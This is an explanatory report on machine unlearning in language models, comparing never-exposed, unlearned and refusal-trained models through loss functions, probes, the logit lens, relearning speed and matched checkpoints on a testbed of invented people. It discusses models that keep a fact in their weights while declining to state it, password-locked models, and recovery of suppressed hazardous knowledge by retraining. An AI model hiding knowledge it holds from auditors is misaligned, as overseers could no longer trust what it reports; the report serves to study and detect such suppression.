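# Distinguishing suppressed from never-learned knowledge in fine-tuned language models

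## Three ways a model can come to not give an answer

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if some of its training data had never been there. For large language models, this nearly always means further training, because building a new model from scratch without the unwanted data costs too much. A language model may fail to give a fact for any of three reasons, and its reply can be identical in each case: the fact may not have been in its training data, its developers may have tried to train the fact out of it, or they may have trained it to decline the question without trying to remove the fact.

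Suppose an invented person, Ilka Moravent, was born in Lisbon. We ask three models "What is Ilka Moravent's birth city?" and none of them answers "Lisbon".

A *never-exposed model* was trained on texts that did not contain the fact. (Papers also call it the oracle, the retrained model or the absent anchor.) An *unlearned model* was trained on the sentence about Lisbon until it could answer, and its developers then trained it again to behave as if it had never seen the sentence. A *refusal-trained model* also learned the fact, but its second round of training aimed only to make it decline, with "I don't know" or "I can't help with that", and not to remove the fact. The wording of a reply is weak evidence of which kind of model produced it. A never-exposed model will often guess a plausible city, but an unlearned model may do so too, and a developer can train a never-exposed model to reply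 "I don't know", just as a refusal-trained model does.

If Ilka Moravent were real and had asked for her data to be deleted, a privacy regulator would want to know which of the three models the company was running. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act as requiring deletion of information in training samples at a user's request. It is doubtful whether a model that still holds her birth city but declines to print it would satisfy such a request. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, ask how anyone can know that information about a person is no longer in a model if the model always abstains when asked about that person.

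The same question has higher stakes for an auditor when the fact is a step in making a pathogen. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, treats outsiders who can only send queries as one kind of threat. Someone who holds a copy of the model can also retrain it, so it matters a great deal whether the knowledge is gone or just missing from the model's answers. Developers have a more everyday reason to make the distinction, which is to fix a model that fails on a fact it should have. They need to add data if the model was never exposed to the fact, and in the other two cases they need to find out which later training step interfered.

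### What happens inside when a model answers

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The computation runs through a stack of *layers*. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) compares never-exposed and unlearned versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 28.

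At each token position the model carries a vector, a long list of numbers, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the step as

$$X^{\ell+1} = X^{\ell} + A^{\ell} + M^{\ell}$$

where $X^{\ell}$ is the vector on arrival at layer $\ell$, $A^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's attention component, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and $M^{\ell}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value at a given layer and position is a *hidden state*. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer wrote stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns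 the vector into one score per token, called a logit, and a normalising step turns the logits into probabilities.

Researchers usually report these probabilities as natural logarithms, in units called *nats*. A probability of 0.97 is −0.03 nats, an even guess among twelve cities is −2.5, and one chance in ten thousand is −9.2. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so ten nats is a factor of roughly 22,000. The scale is useful here because two models can both have stopped answering "Lisbon" while one gives it a probability thousands of times smaller than the other does.

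Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from what the trainer wants. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a model that has already had its main training, generally with much less data. Trainers save copies of the weights along the way, called *checkpoints*. An unlearning run produces a series of checkpoints, from one that still answers freely to one that may not answer anything sensibly.

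The *forget set*, $D_F$, contains the facts the model should lose, and the *retain set*, $D_R$, contains the facts it should keep. In the running example, $D_F$ would contain the birth cities of Ilka Moravent and some other invented people, and $D_R$ would contain those of a different group of invented people.

### How the second round of training works

Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as a fine-tuned model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone, that is, like a never-exposed model. Since the developer normally has no such model to copy, every practical method chases a substitute. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general form as

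$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_F(\theta; D_F) + \lambda\, \ell_R(\theta; D_R)$$

with $\theta$ for the weights, one loss term for forgetting, one for retaining, and a number $\lambda$ that sets the balance. They sort twelve methods by the forgetting term: some push the model's output away from what it used to be, some disturb its hidden states, and some train in an explicit rejection. In the formulas below, $x$ is a question, $y$ its true answer, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ the probability that the model gives to that answer.

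**Gradient ascent.** Ordinary training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which raises the probability of the right answer. Gradient ascent turns the sign round on the forget set and minimises

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

Gradient ascent on the loss should roughly undo the descent that taught the fact. It lowers the log-probability of "Lisbon", which has no lower bound. The size of the gradient on the answer's logit is proportional to $1 - \pi_\theta(y|x)$. When the model gives Lisbon a probability of 0.97, this factor is only 0.03; once the probability has fallen to one in ten thousand, the factor is nearly 1 and stays there for the rest of the run. Zhang and colleagues make the same calculation for a toy classifier and blame this effect for what they call catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, forgetting improves briefly, then the model drifts far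 from its starting point and begins to produce gibberish. The loss doesn't protect other knowledge or determine which answer replaces Lisbon.

**Gradient difference.** The obvious repair is to keep training normally on the retain set at the same time:

$$L_{GD} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

In the version that Maini and colleagues use, the trainer draws one random retain example for every forget example. This keeps the retain answers probable while the forget answers become less so. However, the retain term can't fall below zero and the forget term has no lower limit, so a large enough drop on Lisbon outweighs any finite damage elsewhere. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that the forget loss often dominates in practice. Knowledge in neither set is protected only by what it happens to share with the retain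 examples.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO).** Zhang and colleagues start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. They strike out the preferred answer and treat the fact to be forgotten as the bad half of the pair. What is left is

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

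where $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive number that the trainer chooses. NPO therefore pushes on a ratio: how probable Lisbon is now, relative to how probable it used to be. This loss does have a floor, at zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, example by example, by the weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

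which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was. In a simple logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights under gradient ascent move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and under NPO only in proportion to its logarithm.

How soon NPO stops pushing an answer's probability down depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a thousandth of its old probability gets a weight of about 0.002, so the pushing has almost stopped. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Kaleem uses, the same answer still gets a weight of 0.67, and the log-probability of Lisbon has to fall by about 29 nats before the weight drops to a tenth. A never-exposed model would give Lisbon the probability of a fair guess, but NPO has no term that refers to that level, so it keeps pushing the probability below it. The basic loss also leaves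 out the retain set, which is why most users add a retain term like the one in gradient difference, and it has no term for hidden states.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).** Fan and colleagues trace this method to *The WMDP Benchmark*. It leaves the output alone and works on the residual stream at one chosen layer $\ell$:

$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left\|h_\theta^{\ell}(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left\|h_\theta^{\ell}(x) - h_{orig}^{\ell}(x)\right\|^2$$

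Here $h^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $u$ is a random unit vector, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The trainer draws $u$ once before the run and keeps it fixed, as the LessWrong post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* notes. Training moves the hidden state towards this meaningless vector on texts from the forget set and keeps it close to the original model's on retain texts. Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, a related method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used a more meaningful target. It took the difference between the original model's hidden states for "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it, and pushed the hidden states for forget texts in that direction.

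The RMU loss does not include the probability of "Lisbon". If that probability falls, it is because the layers above $\ell$ receive a vector unlike any they received in training, and the loss does not determine what they output in response. The loss does not directly constrain the layers below $\ell$ either. A trainer chooses which layers to update, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats that choice as a way to control how local the change is. For the sibling method, updating layer $\ell$ and the two below it was enough. The layers beneath those then compute exactly what they did before, including any information about Ilka Moravent. Another practical problem is that the loss steers *texts*, while the developer wants to remove *facts*. Kaleem's forget and retain prompts shared the same sentence templates, so steering every token of the forget prompts interfered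 with protecting the retain prompts, and he had to confine the steering to the last token of the prompt and the answer.

**Tuning towards "I don't know".** The trainer replaces the true answer with a refusal $r$ and trains in the normal direction on both sets:

$$L_{IDK} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r|x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Maini and colleagues draw $r$ from a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer". Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the refusal, and Lisbon's probability falls only because probabilities sum to one. Suppose the model used to put 0.97 on Lisbon and 0.03 on the eleven other cities it might name. After tuning, it puts 0.99 on the opening of a refusal, and the remaining 0.01 may well be divided as before, with 0.0097 on Lisbon and 0.0003 on the rest. In that case, anyone who can rule out the refusal recovers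 Lisbon with the original probability of 0.97. The loss does not require the odds among cities to stay the same, but it gives no reason for them to change. It also does not limit how far refusals spread to questions outside the retain set. Zhang and colleagues found that models tuned like this tend to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

Maini and colleagues and Fan and colleagues count refusal tuning as an unlearning method, but this report calls a model that has had only this treatment refusal-trained. Some training combines refusal tuning with unlearning. With the full DPO loss, for example, a trainer can use the refusal as the preferred answer and the true fact as the rejected one, which makes the refusal more likely and the fact less likely relative to it. Because this training partly targets the fact, this report groups the resulting model with the unlearned models.

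None of these losses includes the behaviour of a model that never saw the data, which is what unlearning is meant to imitate. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), who work on models that take images as well as text, criticise suppressing methods for lowering the probability of the old answer without specifying what should replace it. They propose that in a forced choice the true answer should come neither first nor reliably last, since a model that always ranks Lisbon last also reveals that Lisbon is the answer. *Distinguishable Deletion* proposes a different target, an output spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. This target is definite, but a model that had never heard of Ilka Moravent would not produce it. Asked for Moravent's birthplace, such a model would still have learned that birth cities are cities,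 and would put far more probability on "Madrid" than on "seven".

### What it could mean that the model knows the fact

People can mean at least three things when they say a model "knows" Ilka Moravent's birth city, and much of the disagreement over whether unlearning works comes from confusing them.

In the behavioural sense, the model knows the fact if it answers "Lisbon" when asked. This depends on the format of the question. A model may decline an open question but still pick Lisbon from a list, and even a model that was never exposed to the fact will be right about one time in twelve if it guesses among twelve cities.

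In another sense, the model knows the fact if, while it processes the question, the hidden states in its residual stream contain a pattern from which one can decode that the city is Lisbon. This can be done with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) or with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. The model can know the fact in this sense without using the pattern.

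In the last sense, which concerns the weights, a model knows a fact if a little fine-tuning brings it back unusually fast. The speed should be compared with that of a model that never saw the fact but otherwise had the same training. This control is needed because a model that has learned sixty other people's birth cities has also learned the form of such facts, and may pick up a new one quickly without having seen it before.

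A model can stop giving an answer even though the answer can still be read from its hidden states. Suppose a model answers "Lisbon" and we change only its last layer, so that this layer subtracts whatever raises Lisbon's score. The model no longer gives the answer, but every hidden state below the last layer is exactly the same as before, so any method that could find Lisbon there still can.

A separation between hidden states and weights needs a closer look at the MLP. Hong and colleagues describe it, following earlier work, as a kind of memory. It holds a set of value vectors $v_i$, which carry factual content, and its output is a weighted sum of them,

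$$M^{\ell} = \sum_i m_i\, v_i$$

in which the coefficients $m_i$ depend on the text the model is reading. Imagine that one value vector carries "Lisbon", and that its coefficient is large whenever Ilka Moravent's name comes up. Now change the weights that compute the coefficient so that it is zero for her name. The value vector sits untouched in the weights but adds nothing to the residual stream, and a probe trained on hidden states finds no Lisbon there. A small adjustment to the coefficient would bring the whole fact back. If the unlearning run switched off everyone in the forget set through one shared change, then retraining on a few of those people could restore the others as well, including people whom the retraining never mentioned. Facts in real models are surely less tidily stored than this, but the example needs only to be possible.

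The reverse case is easy to produce. If the prompt of a never-exposed model includes the sentence "Ilka Moravent's birth city is Lisbon", the model will very likely answer correctly when asked where she was born. "Lisbon" will also be readable from its hidden states, because the word has just passed through them. But the model's weights hold nothing about her, so once the sentence is removed from the prompt, the model has to learn the fact from scratch.

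Without such help, a never-exposed model lacks the fact in all of these senses, lucky guesses aside, which makes it a useful standard. A refusal-trained model lacks the fact in the behavioural sense, but its training gives no particular reason to expect that it lacks the fact in the others. For an unlearned model, the loss function doesn't settle which senses apply. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO constrain the output but not the hidden states, while RMU constrains the hidden states at a single layer. None of these methods has a loss term for how quickly the fact would return.

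## Building reference models whose knowledge is known

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on an unlearned model's hidden states, and the probe can't recover Ilka Moravent's city. The unlearning may have removed the fact, or the probe may be too weak to detect it. Running the probe again on the same model won't settle this. The researcher first has to test it on models built so that their knowledge is known, including at least one that stores the fact but suppresses it in its output and one that was never trained on it.

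Reference models whose knowledge is known can show when a test of unlearning is too strict, as they did in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026). Yang and Yeung first counted unlearning as successful if a model no longer favoured the forgotten facts, if its loss on the retained facts was at most 0.5 nats, and if its predictions on other text returned to within 0.5 nats of the original model's after retraining on the forgotten facts. Only 3 of 820 unlearned models passed, but models never exposed to the forgotten facts also passed in only 1 of 45 cases. The original model, which had lost nothing, missed the limit on retained facts in 41 of 45. The limits were too strict for almost any model in the study, so the low pass rate was poor evidence about unlearning.

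Some unlearning measures have been tested on models whose knowledge is known, although Kaleem claims that nobody had tested probes, the logit lens or relearning speed this way. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes a test of twelve measures on 60 models. Thirty had been trained on facts about invented authors, presented in varied formats, and thirty on similar material without those facts. Each measure was evaluated by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random model from the taught group above a random model from the untaught group. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the measure cannot tell the groups apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The twelve measures had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.95. ROUGE, which counts word overlap with the true answer, had an AUROC of 0.79, so it ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round even when nobody has tried to hide the knowledge.

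*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies the same design to twenty measures, including an internal one that replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the idea to models that take images as well as text. Neither group of thirty includes a model that has the facts but has been trained to withhold them. A measure could separate taught from untaught models very well and still fail on such a model, which is the case that matters most after unlearning.

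### A testbed of invented people

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a single fact, a birth city. He divided the people evenly among twelve cities, including Lisbon, whose names are each one token in both of his models, so the model's answer, the probe and the logit lens all concern the same token. With a two-token name, a probe might detect the first token while the model got the second wrong.

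Of the 156 people, 48 belong to the forget set and 60 to the retain set. The other 48 are *control entities*, included to measure general damage, and no model learns about them. If unlearning makes the control people's true cities less probable, it has disturbed more than the forget facts, and this general damage is enough to explain a drop of the same size among the forget people.

The training set has 972 short records, nine for each person in the forget and retain sets, built on phrasings such as "was born in the city of" and "grew up in". Other phrasings appear only in the test questions. The two models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million), are tiny by current standards, partly by design, because each reference requires another training run. Kaleem trained GPT-2 on an ordinary processor and Qwen3 on a single modest graphics card.

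For his *present reference*, he fine-tunes all the base model's weights on all 972 records until the model gets nearly every forget and retain city right. This takes four passes through the data for GPT-2 and three for Qwen3. On the control people, the present model scores 0.10, close to the 0.083 expected from blind guessing. He trains a second present model with a different random seed to check that the result is repeatable.

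The *never-exposed reference* is trained from the same base model for the same number of passes, but only on the 540 records about the retain people. Kaleem trained three with different seeds. They name the right city for 2 to 6 per cent of the forget questions, about what chance would produce for a group of 48 people.

Leaving out the forget records also shortens the training. With batches of eight, the present GPT-2 model takes roughly 490 update steps and the never-exposed one roughly 270. The never-exposed model has therefore trained less on the sentence patterns and seen fewer invented names, differences unrelated to knowing where Ilka Moravent was born. Adding records about other invented people could have made up for the missing training, much as *OpenUnlearning* trained its untaught models on similarly structured data. The control entities reveal some of the problem, because a general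 effect of longer training should appear on them too.

The *suppressed reference* begins as a copy of the present one. Kaleem freezes its embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), output matrix and lowest $k$ layers, then trains the remaining layers using NPO with a retain term. Training stops when the model meets fixed limits on forgetting and damage. For GPT-2, which has twelve layers, $k=11$ leaves only the last layer trainable and $k=9$ leaves the last three. For Qwen3, which has 28, $k=27$ leaves only the last layer trainable and $k=21$ leaves the last seven.

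### Do the frozen layers hold the city?

Kaleem describes the facts as still encoded below layer $k$ "by construction". This runs together two claims that need different support.

The frozen layers compute exactly what they compute in the present model. We don't need an experiment to show this, because both models have the same weights below layer $k$, so the residual stream leaving those layers is identical.

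Freezing can't guarantee the other claim, that this residual stream contains the city. The present model learned with all its layers trainable, so it may have stored the link between Ilka Moravent and Lisbon above the layers that were later frozen. The frozen layers would then be unchanged but would never have held the fact, and NPO could have erased it from the layers that did.

There is experimental evidence for this possibility. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) taught language models invented facts about films, then looked for where the knowledge was stored. They ran the original model with fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen components and token positions, to see which swaps let it recall the new facts. They found that the model sometimes attaches the information to a person's name as it reads the name, and later layers only carry it forward. At other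 times, the model retrieves the information at the last token before the answer. In Gemma and Llama 3, the weights most responsible for this retrieval were in the last quarter of the layers. Either route alone could be enough for some prompts. The last quarter is also the part of the network that NPO can change in GPT-2 Small at $k=9$ (the top three layers) and in Qwen3 at $k=21$ (the top seven).

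Nief and colleagues found much weaker late retrieval in GPT2-XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama 3. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-2 Small, but they tested neither of Kaleem's models. The claim therefore has to be checked separately for each freezing depth, using readings from the frozen layers.

| Suppressed reference | Layers NPO could change | Evidence that the frozen layers hold the city |
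|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, $k=11$ | 11 | Direct: a probe after layer 9, which is frozen, finds it (AUROC 0.91 against the never-exposed model) |
| GPT-2, $k=9$ | 9 to 11 | Indirect: layer 9 is where the city becomes linearly readable, and it is the first trained layer |
| Qwen3, $k=27$ | 27 | Direct: the logit lens finds it in the middle layers, which are frozen (AUROC at least 0.88) |
| Qwen3, $k=21$ | 21 to 27 | Indirect: the probe reads layer 21, which is the first trained layer |

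The shallow freezes pass. With $k=11$ and $k=27$, Kaleem's own readings come from layers that NPO could not touch, and the city is there.

With $k=9$ the case is weaker. The probe after layer 9 still does well, at 0.88, but layer 9 had been trained with NPO. We know the probe reads the stream after this layer because the stream entering layer 9 is identical in the two GPT-2 references and would have given identical scores, not 0.91 and 0.88. The same reasoning applies to the logit lens, which Kaleem summarises by its peak over the middle layers. The peaks are 1.00 for $k=11$ and 0.98 for $k=9$, so for at least some people the reading must depend on layer 9 or higher. He also shows that the suppressed references match the present model exactly up to the freezing point, but they would do so even if the layers below it contained no information about the forget people.

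The fact is still present in the $k=9$ and $k=21$ models, since a probe finds the city in the stream just after the first trained layer. Either it arrives from the frozen layers below, perhaps attached to the name and not yet moved to the last token, or that layer's own weights still supply it after NPO. For most purposes, either model is a fair example of one that encodes a fact and doesn't state it. But we know this because a probe detected the fact, so it is somewhat circular to use the same model as independent proof that probes detect hidden facts. The $k=11$ and $k=27$ models avoid some of this circularity because their frozen layers come from a model that answers the question, although showing how far down the fact reaches still requires a probe or a lens.

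Other ways of building a suppressed reference avoid this difficulty. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, froze all of an image classifier except its final linear layer, then retrained that layer to imitate the original's outputs with one class removed. The original classifier recognised that class by applying a single linear layer to the same features, so its correct answers already prove that the features contain the information needed to recognise it. Kaleem's references have at least one whole transformer layer above the frozen part, and a transformer layer can contribute facts of its own.

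Jeon and colleagues also tested what various unlearned classifiers retained by training a new final layer for each on 2 per cent of the data. Several recovered more than 82 per cent accuracy on the forgotten class, while a classifier retrained from scratch without that class reached no more than 41 per cent. The latter figure indicates how much of the recovery comes from features that were never trained on the class.

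Yang and Yeung went further by leaving the present model's weights unchanged. One of their suppressed references is the present model with 10 subtracted from the score of each forgotten answer token. Another sends any prompt that contains a forgotten name to the base model, and all other prompts to the present model. The knowledge is clearly intact in both. These references are less realistic, however, because they only add a switch to a model, while an unlearning method changes weights throughout the network. Password-locked models, which are fine-tuned to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, come closer to concealment that a model has learned. Kaleem acknowledges that his references represent only one kind of hiding, and a diagnostic that detects an untouched lower half of a network may well miss other kinds.

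### Ways to make a model that never saw the facts

There are several ways to make a never-exposed reference model, and they don't all guarantee that the model lacks the same knowledge. Making one may therefore be less simple than it seems, even though the model only has to lack something.

Training from scratch on data without the facts gives the cleanest result but costs the most. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They pretrained the models in pairs, with a standard model trained on ordinary English text and a second trained on the same text in closely matching order, with extra passages inserted, including biographies, book extracts and test questions. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched any of the inserted passages, so that the standard model could not learn them from the ordinary text. They also randomly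 assigned each passage to appear between zero and 256 times. The passages assigned zero appearances provide a further control within the second model, which has seen others of the same kind. The insertions make up less than 0.1% of the training text, and the researchers found no loss of general ability from them.

Retraining from a base model, as Kaleem does, takes far less compute than training from scratch, but it is sound only if the base model had not already learned the facts being tested. The people in his data are invented, so no base model's pretraining data included them. For a real person or laboratory procedure, the base model may have learned the fact in pretraining, and leaving it out of the fine-tuning data does not remove it.

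Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, encountered this problem in an image classifier, a vision transformer pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K collection. They fine-tuned it on ten classes, then made a "retrained" version by fine-tuning the pretrained model again without one class, birds. The retrained model never answered "bird". But when they pushed its hidden states towards the features that mark birds in the original model, it classified between 96 and nearly 100 per cent of the bird images correctly, depending on the layer. With a different dataset and petrol pumps as the missing class, the figure rose from 43 per cent at layer 8 to 99 per cent at layer 10. Jang and colleagues conclude that the features come from pretraining and that this kind of retraining does not remove them.

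I put less weight on the exact percentages than on the general point. The push was ten times the difference between the two models' features, and the retrained classifier had never seen an image labelled "bird", so some of the recovered accuracy may have come from the push itself. But the push alone was not enough, since it recovered nothing when an unlearning method had reset layers of the network. The study also concerns visual categories, which are unlike an arbitrary link between a name and a city. A never-exposed reference should have some representation of Lisbon, as every base model does, but it can't have inherited the link from Ilka Moravent to Lisbon. The warning applies to real facts and broad subjects, where a model retrained from a public checkpoint might appear to lack knowledge it has.

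Yang and Yeung use a stricter version of the same approach. Their present model learns four invented forget facts and four invented retain facts through continued pretraining, with ordinary Wikipedia text mixed in. To make the never-exposed reference, they train the base model again on the same stream with the forget facts removed. The stream needs the retain facts because otherwise the base model would be the perfect unlearned model, and an unlearning method could get a perfect score by undoing all the training. Reverting to the base model now removes the retain facts too, raising the loss on them to 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the never-exposed reference.

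### How much two ignorant models differ

Replaying the same training data does not produce the same model, because low-precision arithmetic on graphics processors varies slightly between runs and the differences grow over training. Yang and Yeung measured this effect by building the never-exposed reference three times in one setting for each of five model families. For each fact, they measured how much the log-probability of the answer differed between rebuilds, using phrasings that had not appeared in training. The 90th percentile of these differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the families, with a median of 0.93.

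A difference of 0.93 nats is a factor of about 2.5 in probability, and 2.92 nats is a factor of about 19. Two models with equally little knowledge of Ilka Moravent can therefore differ by that much in the probability they give Lisbon. If an unlearned model in the noisiest family, Qwen, gives her city a tenth of the reference's probability, retraining alone could produce that difference. These estimates are rough because each family's estimate rests on three rebuilds in a single setting with only four forget facts.

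Kaleem estimates the same kind of variation from his three seeds. It is less of a problem in his results because he compares models by AUROC over all 48 forget people, so random variation for individual people largely cancels. On GPT-2, two never-exposed seeds score between 0.44 and 0.56 against a third on every diagnostic he ran on all three. This spread is the *noise floor*, the amount a measure differs between never-exposed models that differ only in random seed. On Qwen3, it widens to 0.37 to 0.63 for two of the measures, including the log-probability of the answer, so a result of 0.6 on either would be within the noise. He has no noise floor for relearning speed because he ran that test on only one never-exposed seed.

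Claims about a group of facts can therefore be much firmer than claims about a single fact. A privacy complaint usually concerns one person, and with only one pair of models it is hard to tell whether a gap of one or two nats on that person's birth city comes from training on her data or from random variation between runs.

### Facts that the remaining data give away

A model that never saw a fact can also answer correctly by inferring it from other training data. If the retain set says that Ilka Moravent's twin brother was born in Lisbon, a never-exposed model may well work out her birthplace, so an unlearned model's correct answer does not show that it kept the fact. Kaleem's dataset avoids this problem because it has one fact per person, and no person's record bears on another's.

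A model can predict TOFU answers fairly well without having trained on them. Yang and Yeung tested the public reference model, which had trained on only 90 per cent of TOFU, and found that its loss on the unseen answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats. On comparable new questions that no model had trained on, the loss was around 8. They call the TOFU facts style-inferable, because a model that has read about the other fictional authors has learned a great deal about what such answers look like. With the threshold for ignorance set at 8 nats, every unlearned model would seem to remember the facts. Their own screening test failed in this way, rejecting all 16 candidates in each of three runs.

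Yang and Yeung derive a general limit from this. Suppose a tester without a never-exposed model would observe the same things in two situations, but the retained data imply the fact in only one of them. The right level of forgetting differs between the two, and the tester can't tell which applies. They prove, under some strong assumptions, that a tester can reliably select among unlearned models without a never-exposed reference exactly when the reference's level can be computed from what the tester observes.

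They also offer a way to see which situation one is in. The quantity of interest is the headroom,

$$G = \overline{\mathrm{NLL}}_{\text{never-exposed}}(F) - \overline{\mathrm{NLL}}_{\text{present}}(F),$$

where NLL is the negative log-probability of the answer, averaged over the forget facts $F$. It is large when only training on $F$ could have taught the facts, and near zero when the rest of the data would have taught them anyway. To estimate it without the never-exposed model, they replace the first term with the loss of the original base model when the supporting evidence stands in its prompt. Over 25 settings in which they varied how far the retained data implied the facts, the estimate ranked the settings almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97) but was off by 1.7 nats on average. That is good enough to sort inferable facts from the others. It is too coarse to stand in for the reference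 itself, given that most families of rebuilt references agree more closely than that.

### Invented subjects as a substitute

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) hold that there is "no true oracle" for large models, because training one from scratch on a corpus that provably excludes a subject needs computing power and data curation that few researchers have. They instead choose subjects that existing models should either know or not know. They use questions about Harry Potter for the known subject and questions about TOFU's invented authors, whom no pretraining text should mention, for the unknown one. None of the ten models they test answers any of the TOFU questions correctly.

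Their diagnostic compares the hidden states for a question before and after its names are replaced. The differences should point in a similar direction across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. The best versions of this measure separated Harry Potter from TOFU in all ten models.

Harry Potter and TOFU's fictitious authors differ in much more than whether a model knows them. The Potter questions all concern one fictional world with a recurring cast, while the TOFU questions are about unrelated people. Replacing the same few names repeatedly changes the hidden states in much the same way each time, so the changes would align to some extent even in a model that had learned nothing about Harry Potter. Peleg and colleagues recognise that replacing names can leave traces of its own, and choose similar-looking substitutes to limit this. They also repeat the comparison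 with Star Wars, but that is another famous saga with a recurring cast, so it has the same weakness. A method could therefore score highly on this comparison by detecting fame or a shared topic rather than knowledge.

The remedy is to keep the subjects the same and vary the training. Kaleem's testbed uses the same 48 people in every comparison and varies what the models learned about them. Peleg and colleagues could do something similar at their own scale by fine-tuning one of their models on a random half of TOFU's fictitious authors and comparing its results on the two halves. This needs no pretraining, so it avoids the expense they cite.

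Their objection does hold for commercial models and real facts. Wei and colleagues show that a never-exposed model can be trained from scratch at 8 billion parameters, but they used at most 500 billion tokens, and Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. Nobody outside a large developer is going to pretrain a frontier model again just to leave out one subject, such as virology, although a developer could filter the subject out before pretraining begins. Everyone else can have a known reference only for facts they plant themselves. Planted facts arrive late in training, in a handful of phrasings, whereas a real fact may appear in hundreds of contexts throughout pretraining. A diagnostic that works on Ilka Moravent has passed a necessary test, but how well it works on real facts learned during pretraining is still an open question.

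## Choosing checkpoints that match in behaviour

To compare an unlearned model with the references, we have to choose which checkpoint from its run will represent the method. If a probe can't find Ilka Moravent's city in a checkpoint that can no longer write a sentence, the run may have erased the fact, or it may have damaged the hidden states in general. If the probe does find the city, but the checkpoint still answers half the forget questions, the method may not have finished unlearning. Comparing methods at different points on the trade-off between forgetting and damage confuses differences in how they forget with differences in how far their runs had progressed.

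The choice of checkpoint can change the size of a result severalfold. In *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of fine-tuning a model on programming without disturbing its answers to other questions. They measured disturbance by how far the model's next-token probabilities on maths problems had moved from the starting model's. When they used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run, their method caused 69 per cent less disturbance than a rival method, LoRA-Null. When they instead required both methods to solve the same number of programming problems, and took the least disturbed checkpoint that did so from the same training runs, the advantage was 15 per cent. The two methods' programming scores were already close in the first comparison, at 71.4 and 72.0 per cent, but LoRA-Null's checkpoint came from its last epoch,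 and its earlier checkpoints solved almost as many problems with much less disturbance.

### A band fixed in advance

Kaleem compares only checkpoints that fall inside a *matching band*, a set of limits on forgetting and damage. One limit is on perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text (the exponential of its average loss per token).

1. Before any run, fix the limits: forget accuracy at most 0.15, retain accuracy at least 0.8 times the present reference's, and perplexity on a fixed set of generic sentences at most 1.2 times the present reference's.
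2. Train, and test the model at fixed intervals (every 40 steps for GPT-2, every 20 for Qwen3).
3. Keep the earliest checkpoint that meets all the limits.
4. For Qwen3, try a list of learning rates in order on the first seed, and use the first rate that reaches the band for the other seeds.
5. Exclude any run that never reaches the band, and do not retune it.

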